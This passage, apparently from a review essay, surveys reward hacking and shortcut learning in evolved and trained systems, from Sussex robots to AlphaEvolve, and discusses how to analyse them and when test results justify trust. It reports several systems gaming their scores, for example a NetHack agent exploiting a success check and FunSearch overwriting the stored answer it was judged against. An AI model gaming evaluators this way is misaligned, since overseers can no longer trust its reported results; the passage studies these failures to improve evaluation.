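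Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots are a clearer case of an acceptable solution. Each had two light sensors and two wheels, like Braitenberg's vehicles, and evolution set the strengths of the connections between them. Some of the robots reached the light by spinning in lopsided loops, whereas the classic design steers smoothly towards it. The spinning design kept working at high motor speeds, when the classic design could not correct its course in time. It also tolerated differences between individual robots better and got stuck in corners less often, although it looks inefficient. Anyone who wanted robots that reach a light would accept this design and might even prefer it.

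### The record up to 2026

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to other kinds of AI, with 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the people involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public descriptions. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers staged to see whether a model would misbehave, so nearly all the surprises arose during other work. These stories were also selected, so they can't show how often such surprises happen.

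Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping types, depending on whether the flaw is in the score or in the environment where the system earns it. The boat-racing game *CoastRunners* has a flawed score. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to maximise its points. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

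The dungeon game *NetHack* is an example of a flawed environment. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and one agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. Instead, it hunted, killed and ate a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. During hallucination, the game randomly changes how every monster looks at each step, and the program that checked for success tested only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player. If each change has a 1 in 400 chance of showing the Oracle, a monster that stays next to the player for 1,200 steps has about a 95% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once.

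Mario Krenn's quantum optics program produced a result that looked just as suspicious but was valid. The program combined simulated laboratory parts at random and reported any arrangement that produced a complex form of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn had supplied two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons in three matching colours. He therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found an arrangement with ten.

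After several days of discussion with the physicist Anton Zeilinger, Krenn worked out why. The program had arranged the light paths so that either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, with the two possibilities in superposition. This made the photons' crystal of origin another property to entangle. The technique dated from an experiment in the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about, but nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Krenn's group accepted the result, extended it by hand and published a paper on the idea.

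### Cases that depend on what the author wanted

Whether the two-patch robot succeeded depends on what "approach the triangle" meant. If Harvey and colleagues meant the paper triangle in their arena, the robot did what they asked, and its use of the sloping edge is no reason to withdraw the result. They evidently accepted the controller, since they presented it as a success. Someone who wanted a robot that recognises triangles would reject it after learning that it would probably ignore an upside-down one. Both people could have written the same score, because the arena never contained any other shapes.

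In another hard case, Antoine Cully's team evolved a large repertoire of gaits in simulation so that a six-legged robot could keep walking after damage. The search grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest in each group. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground throughout, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

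Lehman and colleagues list this gait among the valid solutions, while Dharna and colleagues group it with the exploits, even though Jeff Clune, who worked on the robot, helped write both collections. Specifying the robot's purpose more precisely would settle the question, because walking on its elbows is useful if all six feet are broken but not if it has to carry a camera on its back.

The third case involves a tokamak, a machine for fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues trained a neural network to control the coils, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists working with them had not thought possible. But the network used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy and asked the team not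 to use it again, in case something broke.

The plasma really was stable, so by the strict definition this wasn't reward hacking. The solution still fails the acceptance test, because the score left out a side effect that mattered to the physicists. The test thus catches harmful side effects as well as false successes. The team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it, after which it controlled the plasma without the strain.

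### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind in which a language model rewrites high-scoring programs. The user can give the model advice and usually supplies the evaluator, the code that runs and scores each new program. Unlike the random bit flips at Sussex, the model's changes can fit the program's logic.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most of the problems were to find an object with some extreme property, such as the largest set of points that obeys a rule. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that searched for the object, and each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

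According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One improvement was a set of 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid, no three of which form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had guessed that such a set existed but had reached only 110 points after months of trying. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert might have gotten any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed only a day or two. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has also improved known bounds for other classic problems, including the Traveling Salesman Problem.

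The first problem the team tried went badly. They wanted a function f that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself, whatever the shift t between 0 and 1. The score was the smallest value, over all these shifts, of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx ÷ (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The top part measures the overlap, and the bottom part cancels the advantage of making f larger. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score more than 0.411, but AlphaEvolve kept producing highly irregular functions with scores above this limit.

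The flaw was in how the evaluator estimated the integrals. Programs often estimate the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. For example, a curve might be zero except for spikes 10 units high and 0.0001 wide at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The true area is 100 × 10 × 0.0001 = 0.1, but a program that checks the height only at those points estimates an area of 10. If an error like this inflates the top of the fraction more than the bottom, the score can exceed the proven limit.

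Georgiev and colleagues describe other leaks of this kind. For instance, a rule might require a function to be positive everywhere while the evaluator checks only some points. Some experiments also relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. Terence Tao, a coauthor, wrote in a 2025 blog post about the project that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding flaws to exploit in the team's checking code, such as scoring that was too tolerant of approximate solutions.

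One result raises the same difficulty as the two-patch robot. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a method for grids of any size, but scored the method only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 2025 = 45².

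AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for grids whose side length n is a perfect square. These use n + 2√n − 3 tiles, or 2,112 for the Olympiad's grid. One of its programs was optimal for some other sizes but not all. An Olympiad contestant would accept the tiling but would still have to prove that no smaller number works. A mathematician who wanted the general method would reject the program.

### Why the same search produces both

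Selection keeps programs that score higher, whether they contain a better idea or exploit an error in the evaluator. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, produced examples of each. It was applied to the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The researchers noticed a symmetry in one of its programs and restricted the search to symmetrical sets, which led to the largest improvement in a known lower bound in 20 years.

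Alex Novikov, one of those researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also produced programs that altered global variables or returned the wrong type of number. In one case, it found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. A candidate program that runs in the same Python process as its evaluator can make many such changes. It could even redefine the function that returns the length of a list, which would make any score based on that length meaningless.

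Longer searches are more likely to find a rare flaw. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits it, a search through 1,000 independent candidates has a 1% chance of including one, while a search through a million almost certainly will. Selection then favours the exploit if it outscores solutions that do the intended task, which it easily can when their scores have a maximum such as 0.411. Better exploration can have a similar effect. In *NetHack*, researchers trained an agent partly on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent found the hallucination trick, which earlier algorithms had not, and the researchers suspected this was because it explored more of the game.

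A more capable system can also stop using an exploit. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play *Minecraft*, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. A glitch could put an item in the inventory without the agent crafting it, and the item still counted toward the score. One agent kept using the glitch, so it never had the working crafting table it needed to make better tools.

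Another agent, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not settle on this exploit. The researchers suggested that it was better at basic crafting. Real tools led to larger rewards later, so playing properly scored higher than the exploit. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" reward hacking. The *NetHack* result supports this, but the *Minecraft* results suggest that the effect also depends on what a model has learned and on whether the exploit scores higher than doing the real task.

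### How far better evaluators have helped

Researchers have usually been able to fix a flaw once they found it. These examples are from Dharna and colleagues:

| Task | What earned a high score | The exploit | The fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object with a robot claw | Looking successful to a person watching from one angle | The claw moved between the camera and the object | Visual cues that made depth easier to judge |
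| Explore the game *Pokémon Red* | Reaching screens that looked new | The agent stayed near animated water and flowers | A higher threshold for counting a screen as new |
| Write varied programming puzzles | Covering many skills, according to a language model | Comments in the code named skills the puzzle did not need | Showing the language model only the code |
| Find prompts that make a model respond unsafely | A classifier's estimate that the response was unsafe | Some prompts made the classifier flag safe responses | Judging by comparison |

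A fix can also open a new loophole. Krcah, who extended Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how high the lowest block at the start rose above the ground. The search produced a long pole with a few large blocks on top, which scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping, by toppling head first and swinging its foot into the air.

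Charles Ofria needed several attempts to fix a similar problem. To study how self-copying programs cope with harmful mutations, he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

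Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors there.

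None of these accounts measures how often exploits occurred before and after a fix.

Mathematics allows much stricter checking, but a score that only marks solutions as valid or invalid can guide a search poorly because it doesn't show which failures are closer to valid. Georgiev and colleagues addressed this in their work on kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. They scored each arrangement by its total overlap, so that the search could reduce it gradually. They counted an arrangement as a success only when the overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a mathematical argument to turn it into an exact solution. In eleven dimensions, this raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

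On another problem, strict checking may have prevented a false discovery. The team was looking for 65 points in the plane, no eight of which formed the corners of a convex octagon. Finding them would have improved a known bound. To avoid rounding errors, the evaluator rejected any set with two points very close together or three almost in a line. The best set AlphaEvolve found still contained one convex octagon, and the team reported that it had not improved the bound.

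Formal proof is an even stricter check. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, the AI system Deep Think proved that it worked, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proofs for the four-dimensional version were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. A proof checker isn't affected by spikes between sample points or by rounding errors, but it verifies only the statement that people give it. If that statement covered only perfect squares, Lean could verify the Olympiad tilings even though the team still lacked the general method they had asked for.

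## Finding out what an evolved or trained system relies on

To judge whether an unexpected solution is acceptable, people need to know which inputs the system uses, how it turns them into behaviour, and when it will fail. They can know one of these without knowing the others.

Switching off the triangle robot's patches one at a time would show that it needs patches 1 and 2 but not patch 3. This would not reveal its strategy, because ten different rules for driving and turning depend on both patches. Tracing the links in the network shows which rule the robot follows. Predicting whether it would drive to a parallelogram also requires knowing where the patches are and which way the paper slopes.

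### Two robots that found the centre of a room

The Sussex group developed its methods of analysis on simulated robots before the gantry experiments. *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) examines two controllers that evolved for the same task. Each robot had two light sensors and started at a random place, usually near the wall, in a round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. The more time it spent at or near the centre, the higher it scored. The group evolved eight separate populations of 60 for 100 generations, taking about a day of computing per population, and analysed the best controllers from the two most successful populations.

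Both robots went to the centre and stayed there, one by spinning on the spot and the other by driving in tight loops. The first controller, C1, had light sensors pointing 6 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The second, C2, had sensors pointing 60 degrees to either side and drove the robot backwards. The wiring diagrams of their networks had almost nothing in common, so nobody could have worked out either mechanism just by watching the robots.

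### Removing the parts that do nothing

C1's network had 15 units, and the researchers could not tell from its diagram how it worked. They first looked for units that could not affect the motors, such as unit 0, which had no outgoing links. They suspected that many of these units had been useful in earlier generations. They then recorded every unit's activity while the robot drove to the centre, and set aside those that stayed inactive or only dealt with collisions, which left 11 units. One of these, unit 2, was supposed to receive a touch signal but had evolved into an internal switch that responded to light.

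The same steps reduced C2 from 16 units to 12. One of the 12 received the signal from the left light sensor. That unit could only send vetoes, and its input never rose high enough to trigger one, so C2 was steering with only its right sensor.

Some units in C2 only passed on a signal from one other unit at half strength. The researchers redrew each of these as a link with a strength of one half, and two parallel links as a single link with a strength of two. This made the diagram easier to read without changing what the network did.

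Ablation means removing or freezing one part or input of a system to see whether its behaviour depends on it. Thompson did this on the physical chip, holding its cells constant one after another. Cliff and colleagues removed units only from the diagram and do not report running the robots without them. Their conclusions are therefore supported only for the conditions they recorded. In a brighter arena, the left sensor's signal might pass the veto threshold, and C2 would start using both eyes.

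Removing one part at a time can also miss backups. If either of two units can do a job, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing units in combination avoids this mistake, but the time required grows quickly. The triangle controller had ten active units, and there are 1,023 ways to remove one or more of them. At 100 seconds of driving for each, testing them all on the gantry would have taken a little over a day. With twenty units, it would have taken more than three years.

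### What the feedback loops do

The researchers could also do something that biologists studying real nervous systems cannot, which was to switch off the random noise inside the network. C1 worked nearly as well without it, and its route to the centre separated into clear stages:

| Light reaching the sensors | In the network | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| High at the start | Unit 2 vetoes unit 12, while unit 11 is active | Tight turn |
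| Falls as the robot turns to face the wall | Unit 2 stops, so unit 12 excites units 13 and 14 | Brief tight turn the other way |
| Rises again | Unit 2 vetoes unit 12 again, unit 14 stops, and unit 13 keeps itself active | Wide turn towards the centre |
| Falls at the centre | Unit 2 stops, and units 11 to 14 are all active | Spins on the spot |

Unit 13 stays active through the third stage because a feedback loop connects it to itself. Another group of linked units occasionally interrupts unit 11 during the spin, so the robot drifts slightly. This drift helps its score because the light is almost the same everywhere near the centre, and a drifting robot is more likely to pass over the exact middle, where it scores highest.

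In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993) used mathematics to explain a circuit that appeared in nearly all the successful networks they had studied. The circuit is a unit with three or more excitatory loops back to itself. Each loop returns the unit's full output, and the unit then halves the total. With one loop, the output therefore halves at every cycle and dies away. With two, it stays the same, although noise can push it up or down. With three, it grows by half at every cycle.

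An idle unit's noise can produce an output of at most 0.05. With three loops, and ignoring any further noise, an output of 0.05 grows to the maximum of 1 in eight cycles. It then stays there, because the unit receives 3 from its loops, noise can subtract at most 0.1, and half of 2.9 is more than 1. Husbands and colleagues calculated that such a unit will almost certainly reach its maximum within 40 cycles, the shortest time between two steps of the robot's movement. Their formula leaves out a square and so understates how fast the variation grows, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion. The unit can therefore drive a motor steadily without any input from the sensors.

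One of their robots had only touch sensors and evolved to stay away from the walls of a round arena. After about 20 generations, its best controller used one of these units to run the right wheel at full speed and the left at half speed, so the robot drove in a circle. After about 70 generations, the best robot followed a wider path and scored higher. The unit for its right wheel now received signals of about 1.0, 0.25 and 0.1. Half their sum is 0.675, just above the 0.67 at which the motor changed from half speed to full speed.

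Noise kept moving this unit's output between 0.55 and 0.79, so the right wheel kept changing speed. The robot went straight when the wheel ran at half speed and circled when it ran at full speed. Husbands and colleagues thought this would have been difficult to design by hand. Their analysis also implies that the robot could fail without the noise, because the wheel should then stay at one speed and the robot would only circle or only go straight.

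### Treating the robot and the room as one system

C1's network alone doesn't explain why the robot ends up at the centre, because that also depends on how much light reaches the sensors in each part of the arena. *Circle in the Round* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1995) examines this part of the problem. Harvey and colleagues describe the analysis as covering the network's main feedback loops and visual pathways, and how the sensor layout connects the network to its surroundings. The paper's subtitle refers to attractors, which are sets of states that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance.

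In this approach, a single state includes the robot's position, its heading and the activity of every unit. Position and heading determine the light reaching the robot's camera, so the light is no longer an outside input. Because the round arena's walls look the same all the way round, the light depends only on the robot's distance from the centre and its heading relative to the centre.

C1 spins when little light reaches its sensors and drives in a wide curve when there is more. At the centre, the dark wall is equally far away in every direction and fills enough of the view to keep the robot spinning. When the robot is some way from the centre, its spin eventually points the sensors at the far wall, which looks smaller and leaves more of the white floor and ceiling in view. The extra light stops the spin, and the robot drives in a curve that brings it back, so the network and the room together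 make the centre an attractor.

This also shows when C1 should fail. Cliff and colleagues concluded that both controllers depend on the ratio of wall height to arena width because every test had used an arena of one size. In an arena twice as wide with walls of the same height, the wall would be as far from the centre as the opposite wall had been from the edge of the old arena. The centre would therefore be about as bright as the place where the robot used to begin its approach, and C1 should keep driving in curves and never settle. The group did not report this test, but it had begun to vary the arena's size during evolution to get controllers that would work in any round arena.

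Later researchers used the same approach on other evolved agents. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent that had evolved to tell falling circles from falling diamonds.

### Why small networks can be taken apart

The Sussex networks were unusually easy to study. They had two or three visual inputs and about a dozen active units, all with the same thresholds and joined by links of equal strength. The researchers could record everything in the simulated robots, and the arena contained only the robot. In *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues also say they could analyse evolved robot controllers thoroughly because the networks were small.

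Even so, almost none of the networks Cliff and colleagues had analysed had a clearly identifiable structure. Their account of C1 explains all the behaviour they observed when there was no noise. With noise, the robot could switch between its tight and wide turns several times on the way to the centre. Different materials can also need different methods. Garvie and colleagues had to develop a new way to analyse their evolved transistor circuits. They describe the result as insights into how the circuits work, which is less than a full explanation.

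Nobody can read the wiring diagram of a network with millions of connections in this way, so researchers usually start by changing the network's input and checking whether its behaviour changes.

### Pong agents that followed the wrong object

Researchers often find shortcuts this way. A shortcut is a cue that a trained system relies on because it went with the right answer in training, though it may not do so elsewhere. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports one in *Pong*, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. An agent should watch the ball and move its paddle to meet it. But the game's built-in opponent also follows the ball, with a small delay, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height, with a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore play well by copying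 the height of the opponent's paddle.

The researchers noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Fixed formulas calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree then chooses the action through a series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers. In *Pong*, the tree based its choices on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

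To find out whether ordinary agents did the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible, though it still played, and tested agents that had learned the normal game from its images. The ball looked and moved as before. The ordinary agents and the readable ones both fell to the level of random play. Agents trained by a different reinforcement learning method had similar drops in score.

Hiding an object could also harm an agent just by making the screen unfamiliar, so the researchers made another version in which the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball. The decision tree is separate evidence for the shortcut because it contains the comparison between the paddles, but it is direct evidence only about the readable agents. For the others, the shortcut is an inference from how they failed.

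Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem. For the ordinary agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The maps may have correctly identified which objects affected the decision, but they didn't show how the agent combined them. Anyone who saw such a map would probably have assumed that the agent was watching the ball and its opponent.

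The shortcut was easy to remove from the readable agents. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, which could then play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. The ball was therefore a sufficient cue. But it flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been more reliable during training.

Removing an input does not always remove the information it carried. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on nine games without the ready-made relations between objects. Agents that used neural networks did noticeably worse on only one game, while agents that used decision trees did worse on six. The neural networks were probably calculating distances internally from the objects' positions, so a researcher who had studied only those agents might have wrongly concluded that distances didn't matter.

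Someone also has to decide in advance which objects and relations a readable agent can use. Delfosse and colleagues took nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory and chose the list of relations themselves. These objects and relations can't describe the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example.

### Classifiers that need very few pixels

Researchers had already found that an image classifier's answer can depend on very little of the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that were enough to make a network confident in its answer. They worked partly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as birds and trucks. Networks trained on these photographs stayed confident when the researchers masked 95% of the image, even though people could not make out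 anything meaningful in the rest. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, so the remaining 5% is about 51 pixels.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection, pixels near the border of an image could be enough for a network to classify it correctly. Carter and colleagues point out that these patterns are real regularities in the collections. Networks that rely on them could still score highly on new test images from the same source, so an ordinary test would not expose the problem.

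The classifiers resemble the Sussex robot only partly, because the robot received only part of its camera image, while a classifier receives the whole photograph. The experiment shows that a few pixels are enough to produce the classifier's answer, but it may also use the rest. For example, it might recognise a bird equally well from its outline. To find out whether the network needs those few pixels, one would have to remove them and keep everything else.

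### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robots now often run on vision-language-action models, networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In 2025 the best models succeeded on more than 90% of them.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested robot-control models after changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates that had been above 90% could fall to zero. When the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, the robot still made the grasping movement, and its behaviour did not change when they replaced the instruction with meaningless text. The models had apparently memorised which movements went with which scenes.

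Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus*, including lighting, background and camera position. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, which could mean either that the models understood the new wording or that they weren't using the instruction at all. Further experiments showed that they tended to ignore it completely.

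A test can distinguish a robot that follows instructions from one that ignores them only if a new instruction calls for a different action. Suppose a scene allows four tasks, and the tester asks for each equally often. A robot that follows instructions can succeed every time, while one that ignores them and always does the same task will succeed 25% of the time. If every scene in the test allows only one task, both robots can score 100%.

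These experiments give fairly clear evidence about which inputs the models used and some of the conditions under which they fail, but much less about their strategy. A robot that goes to a bowl's usual position may be relying on the position of the table, the background or its own starting pose, and each would lead to different failures.

### Agents built so that people can see what they use

Another option is to restrict the inputs in advance, as the Sussex group did for other reasons when it limited its robot to three patches. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) evolved agents to drive a car round a track in one video game and dodge fireballs in another. The agents could use only ten small patches of the screen at a time.

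The program shrinks each screen to 96 by 96 pixels and divides it into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 by 7 pixels. A small network uses each patch to score the importance of the others. The program keeps the ten patches with the highest total scores and sends the coordinates of their centres to the controller. The controller therefore receives only 20 numbers, not the contents of the patches. Together the ten patches cover at most 490 of the 9,216 pixels, or about 5%.

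Gradient descent can't easily train a network to choose the top ten patches, because a tiny change to the network usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally swaps one patch for another. Evolution doesn't have this difficulty, and it had to set only 3,667 numbers, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions in the agents Tang and colleagues used for comparison. The driving agent averaged 914 points over 100 tests, where 900 counts as solving the game.

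The researchers then changed the look of the driving game without altering the track or the rules, and tested the agents without any further training:

| Agent | Original game | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model (acts on a learned summary of the screen) | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
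| World model trained by evolution | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

The restricted agent coped best with all three changes. Another evolved agent lost almost half its score when the colours changed, so evolution alone can't explain this. The restriction probably helped, since bars and blobs could affect the controller only if they changed which patches were chosen. But the agents also differed in size and structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

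People can watch the ten patches move as the agent plays. In the driving game, most of them sit on the edge of the road and shift to the bends before the car turns. They are mainly on the left, which makes sense because the car always drives anticlockwise. In the fireball game, the patches follow the fireballs, but some also settle on a picture of the player's face at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses the face as a fixed point to judge how far away the fireballs are.

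That is a reasonable guess, but the patches can't confirm it, because they show where the agent gets its information, not what the controller does with it. Moving the face would be one way to test it. The patches outside the top ten also matter, since all 529 take part in the vote. A change in the background could in principle alter the result and send the controller different coordinates.

### The same picture from two different networks

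C1 and C2 came from the same evolutionary method and produced similar behaviour with different networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same picture but came from two different methods. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness or colour, so running it on every point draws the whole picture. One can also draw the output of any hidden unit as a picture, which makes the network's interior unusually easy to study.

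The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for new ones. One of the evolved pictures looks like a skull. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved pictures, and the copies looked almost identical.

The networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, units tended to correspond to recognisable parts or to the symmetry of the whole face, and changing a single connection could open and close the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, fragments of the picture were scattered over many units, and changing a connection usually distorted several unrelated parts of the face at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. They worry that something similar in large models could limit how well they generalise and learn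 new things.

Two systems can therefore produce the same output but work differently. The comparison is weaker evidence that evolution produces tidier networks, because Picbreeder's visitors had no final picture in mind and built on one another's choices over many generations, while gradient descent started with the finished skull as its target. The difference in tidiness may come from this gradual, human-guided process and have little to do with mutation and selection. The Sussex networks also evolved, but towards a fixed score, and researchers rarely found a clear structure in them.

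### What analysis can manage in large networks

The methods that worked on C1 don't scale to a large language model, which has billions of connections. Even a network with a million units has about 500 billion pairs of units, so researchers can't test every pair to see whether one unit backs up the other. A unit may also take part in many unrelated calculations, so removing it disturbs all of them. Researchers can still test a particular explanation by changing the parts it involves and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. But a successful test doesn't show what the rest of the network does, or what the same parts do on other inputs.

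## Whether good test results justify trust in a system nobody understands

Researchers can't fully explain a large network by taking it apart, so people mostly decide whether to trust one by how well it does in tests. There is a simple argument for caution about this:

1. The system passed its tests.
2. The search that produced it keeps any candidate that passes those tests, however the candidate does it.
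3. Nobody knows what the system relies on, and that may be absent elsewhere.
4. The results therefore support trust only under conditions like those tested.

### How selection weakens a test

Passing a test is good evidence for a design if a bad design would probably have failed. It is weaker evidence when a search used the same test to select the design, because the search also keeps designs that pass for the wrong reason.

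Suppose someone thinks a gantry controller is equally likely to head for the white target or to steer by spots of light on the walls. If both kinds always reach the target from the usual corner, a success there leaves the odds at one to one. But if, from a new corner, controllers that head for the target succeed 90% of the time and those that steer by the spots succeed 10% of the time, a single success raises the odds to nine to one that the controller heads for the target. Harvey and colleagues had evolved controllers of both kinds, and they needed new starting positions and a moving target to tell them apart.

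Selection also favours lucky controllers. A controller that succeeds 80% of the time has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding in all four of its trials. In a population of thirty such controllers, about twelve would do so in any one generation. An unbiased estimate of their reliability needs new trials that weren't used to select them.

The system may still work far outside the conditions in which it was tested, although the original results can't show that it will. The controller for the narrow white target, for example, worked in several situations that had not occurred during its evolution.

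The limit is hard to locate, though, because any two situations differ in countless ways, and which differences matter depends on what the system relies on. Horswill knew that a patterned carpet would confuse Polly, but someone who has only watched an opaque system pass its tests doesn't know which changes to worry about. They can't be sure a new situation is like those tested, even when it looks the same to them.

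### The gantry under different lights

A person can see a white triangle on a dark wall in daylight or fluorescent light, but the gantry controllers were much more sensitive to the difference. Screening the arena from daylight made the trials more consistent but did not make the controllers less dependent on the lighting.

Jakobi, citing Phil Husbands, reports that the controllers for the triangle task were about 80% reliable under certain constrained lighting. They failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day, or if the overhead lights were not on in the right way. The group then hung lamps above the gantry, each turning on and off at a different frequency. Under these "disco lights", the controllers that had previously done well failed completely. When Jakobi wrote in 1997, nobody had evolved a controller on the real gantry that could cope with the disco lights.

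The 80% figure comes from a personal communication, and Jakobi doesn't say how many trials were behind it or the complete failure. But the main point doesn't depend on exact numbers, since the task and the shapes stayed the same and only the lighting changed.

Studying the circuit of the triangle controller that Harvey and colleagues analysed could have given some warning of failure. Its vetoes probably start when a patch reaches a brightness of about 12. Under the lamps, according to Jakobi, a camera pixel pointing at the dark wall could read anything up to 13. A patch on bare wall could therefore set off a veto that had previously needed white paper. Patch 2 might also look bright while patch 1 looked dark with no triangle in view, and the robot would then drive forward as if it had seen one.

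Jakobi doesn't describe how the controllers failed, so this is only a plausible explanation. Still, someone who knew the circuit and took a few readings under the lamps would have expected trouble, even though the successes under steady light gave no sign of it.

### Jakobi's answer: make everything else unreliable

Jakobi's 1997 paper is the most constructive reply to the argument for caution. Jakobi accepts that evolution will exploit any dependable feature, and uses this to control what a solution can rely on. If a feature changes unpredictably from trial to trial, a controller that depends on it will do badly in some trials and lose out to one that ignores it.

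The method is for building simulations, and it has three steps:

1. List the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the solution may use, and model them. They must be enough for the task.
2. Vary everything else in the simulation at random from one trial to the next, so that no controller can depend on it and still score well reliably.
3. Vary the permitted interactions slightly as well, so that controllers must tolerate the differences between the model and the real world.

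The variation has to happen between trials. A controller can come to depend on noise that is present throughout every trial, as the one that needed doubled noise did.

Jakobi illustrates the second step with a sensor that returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The programmer has to decide how to distribute the simulated values, which could all be 7 or could spread across the whole range. If that choice has no counterpart in reality, the simulation should change it from trial to trial, so that the controller can rely only on the value being between 0 and 13.

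The first experiment used a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from one side as it drove up the corridor, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the junction. It therefore had to retain some trace of the light after passing it.

The simulation contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. This worked because the Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so their readings in a T-maze are the same as in a straight corridor almost everywhere. They differ at the junction, where the simulation had a solid wall behind the robot and the real maze had an opening. Jakobi made the readings from that stretch of wall vary arbitrarily, so they were sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random.

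The simulation took about 300 lines of code. One of the evolved controllers then ran in a real maze and turned the correct way in all 60 trials. The real corridors were 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, while the simulated ones had ranged from 13 to 23 cm, so the controller also worked in a corridor slightly narrower than any it had evolved in.

### The triangle task under the lamps

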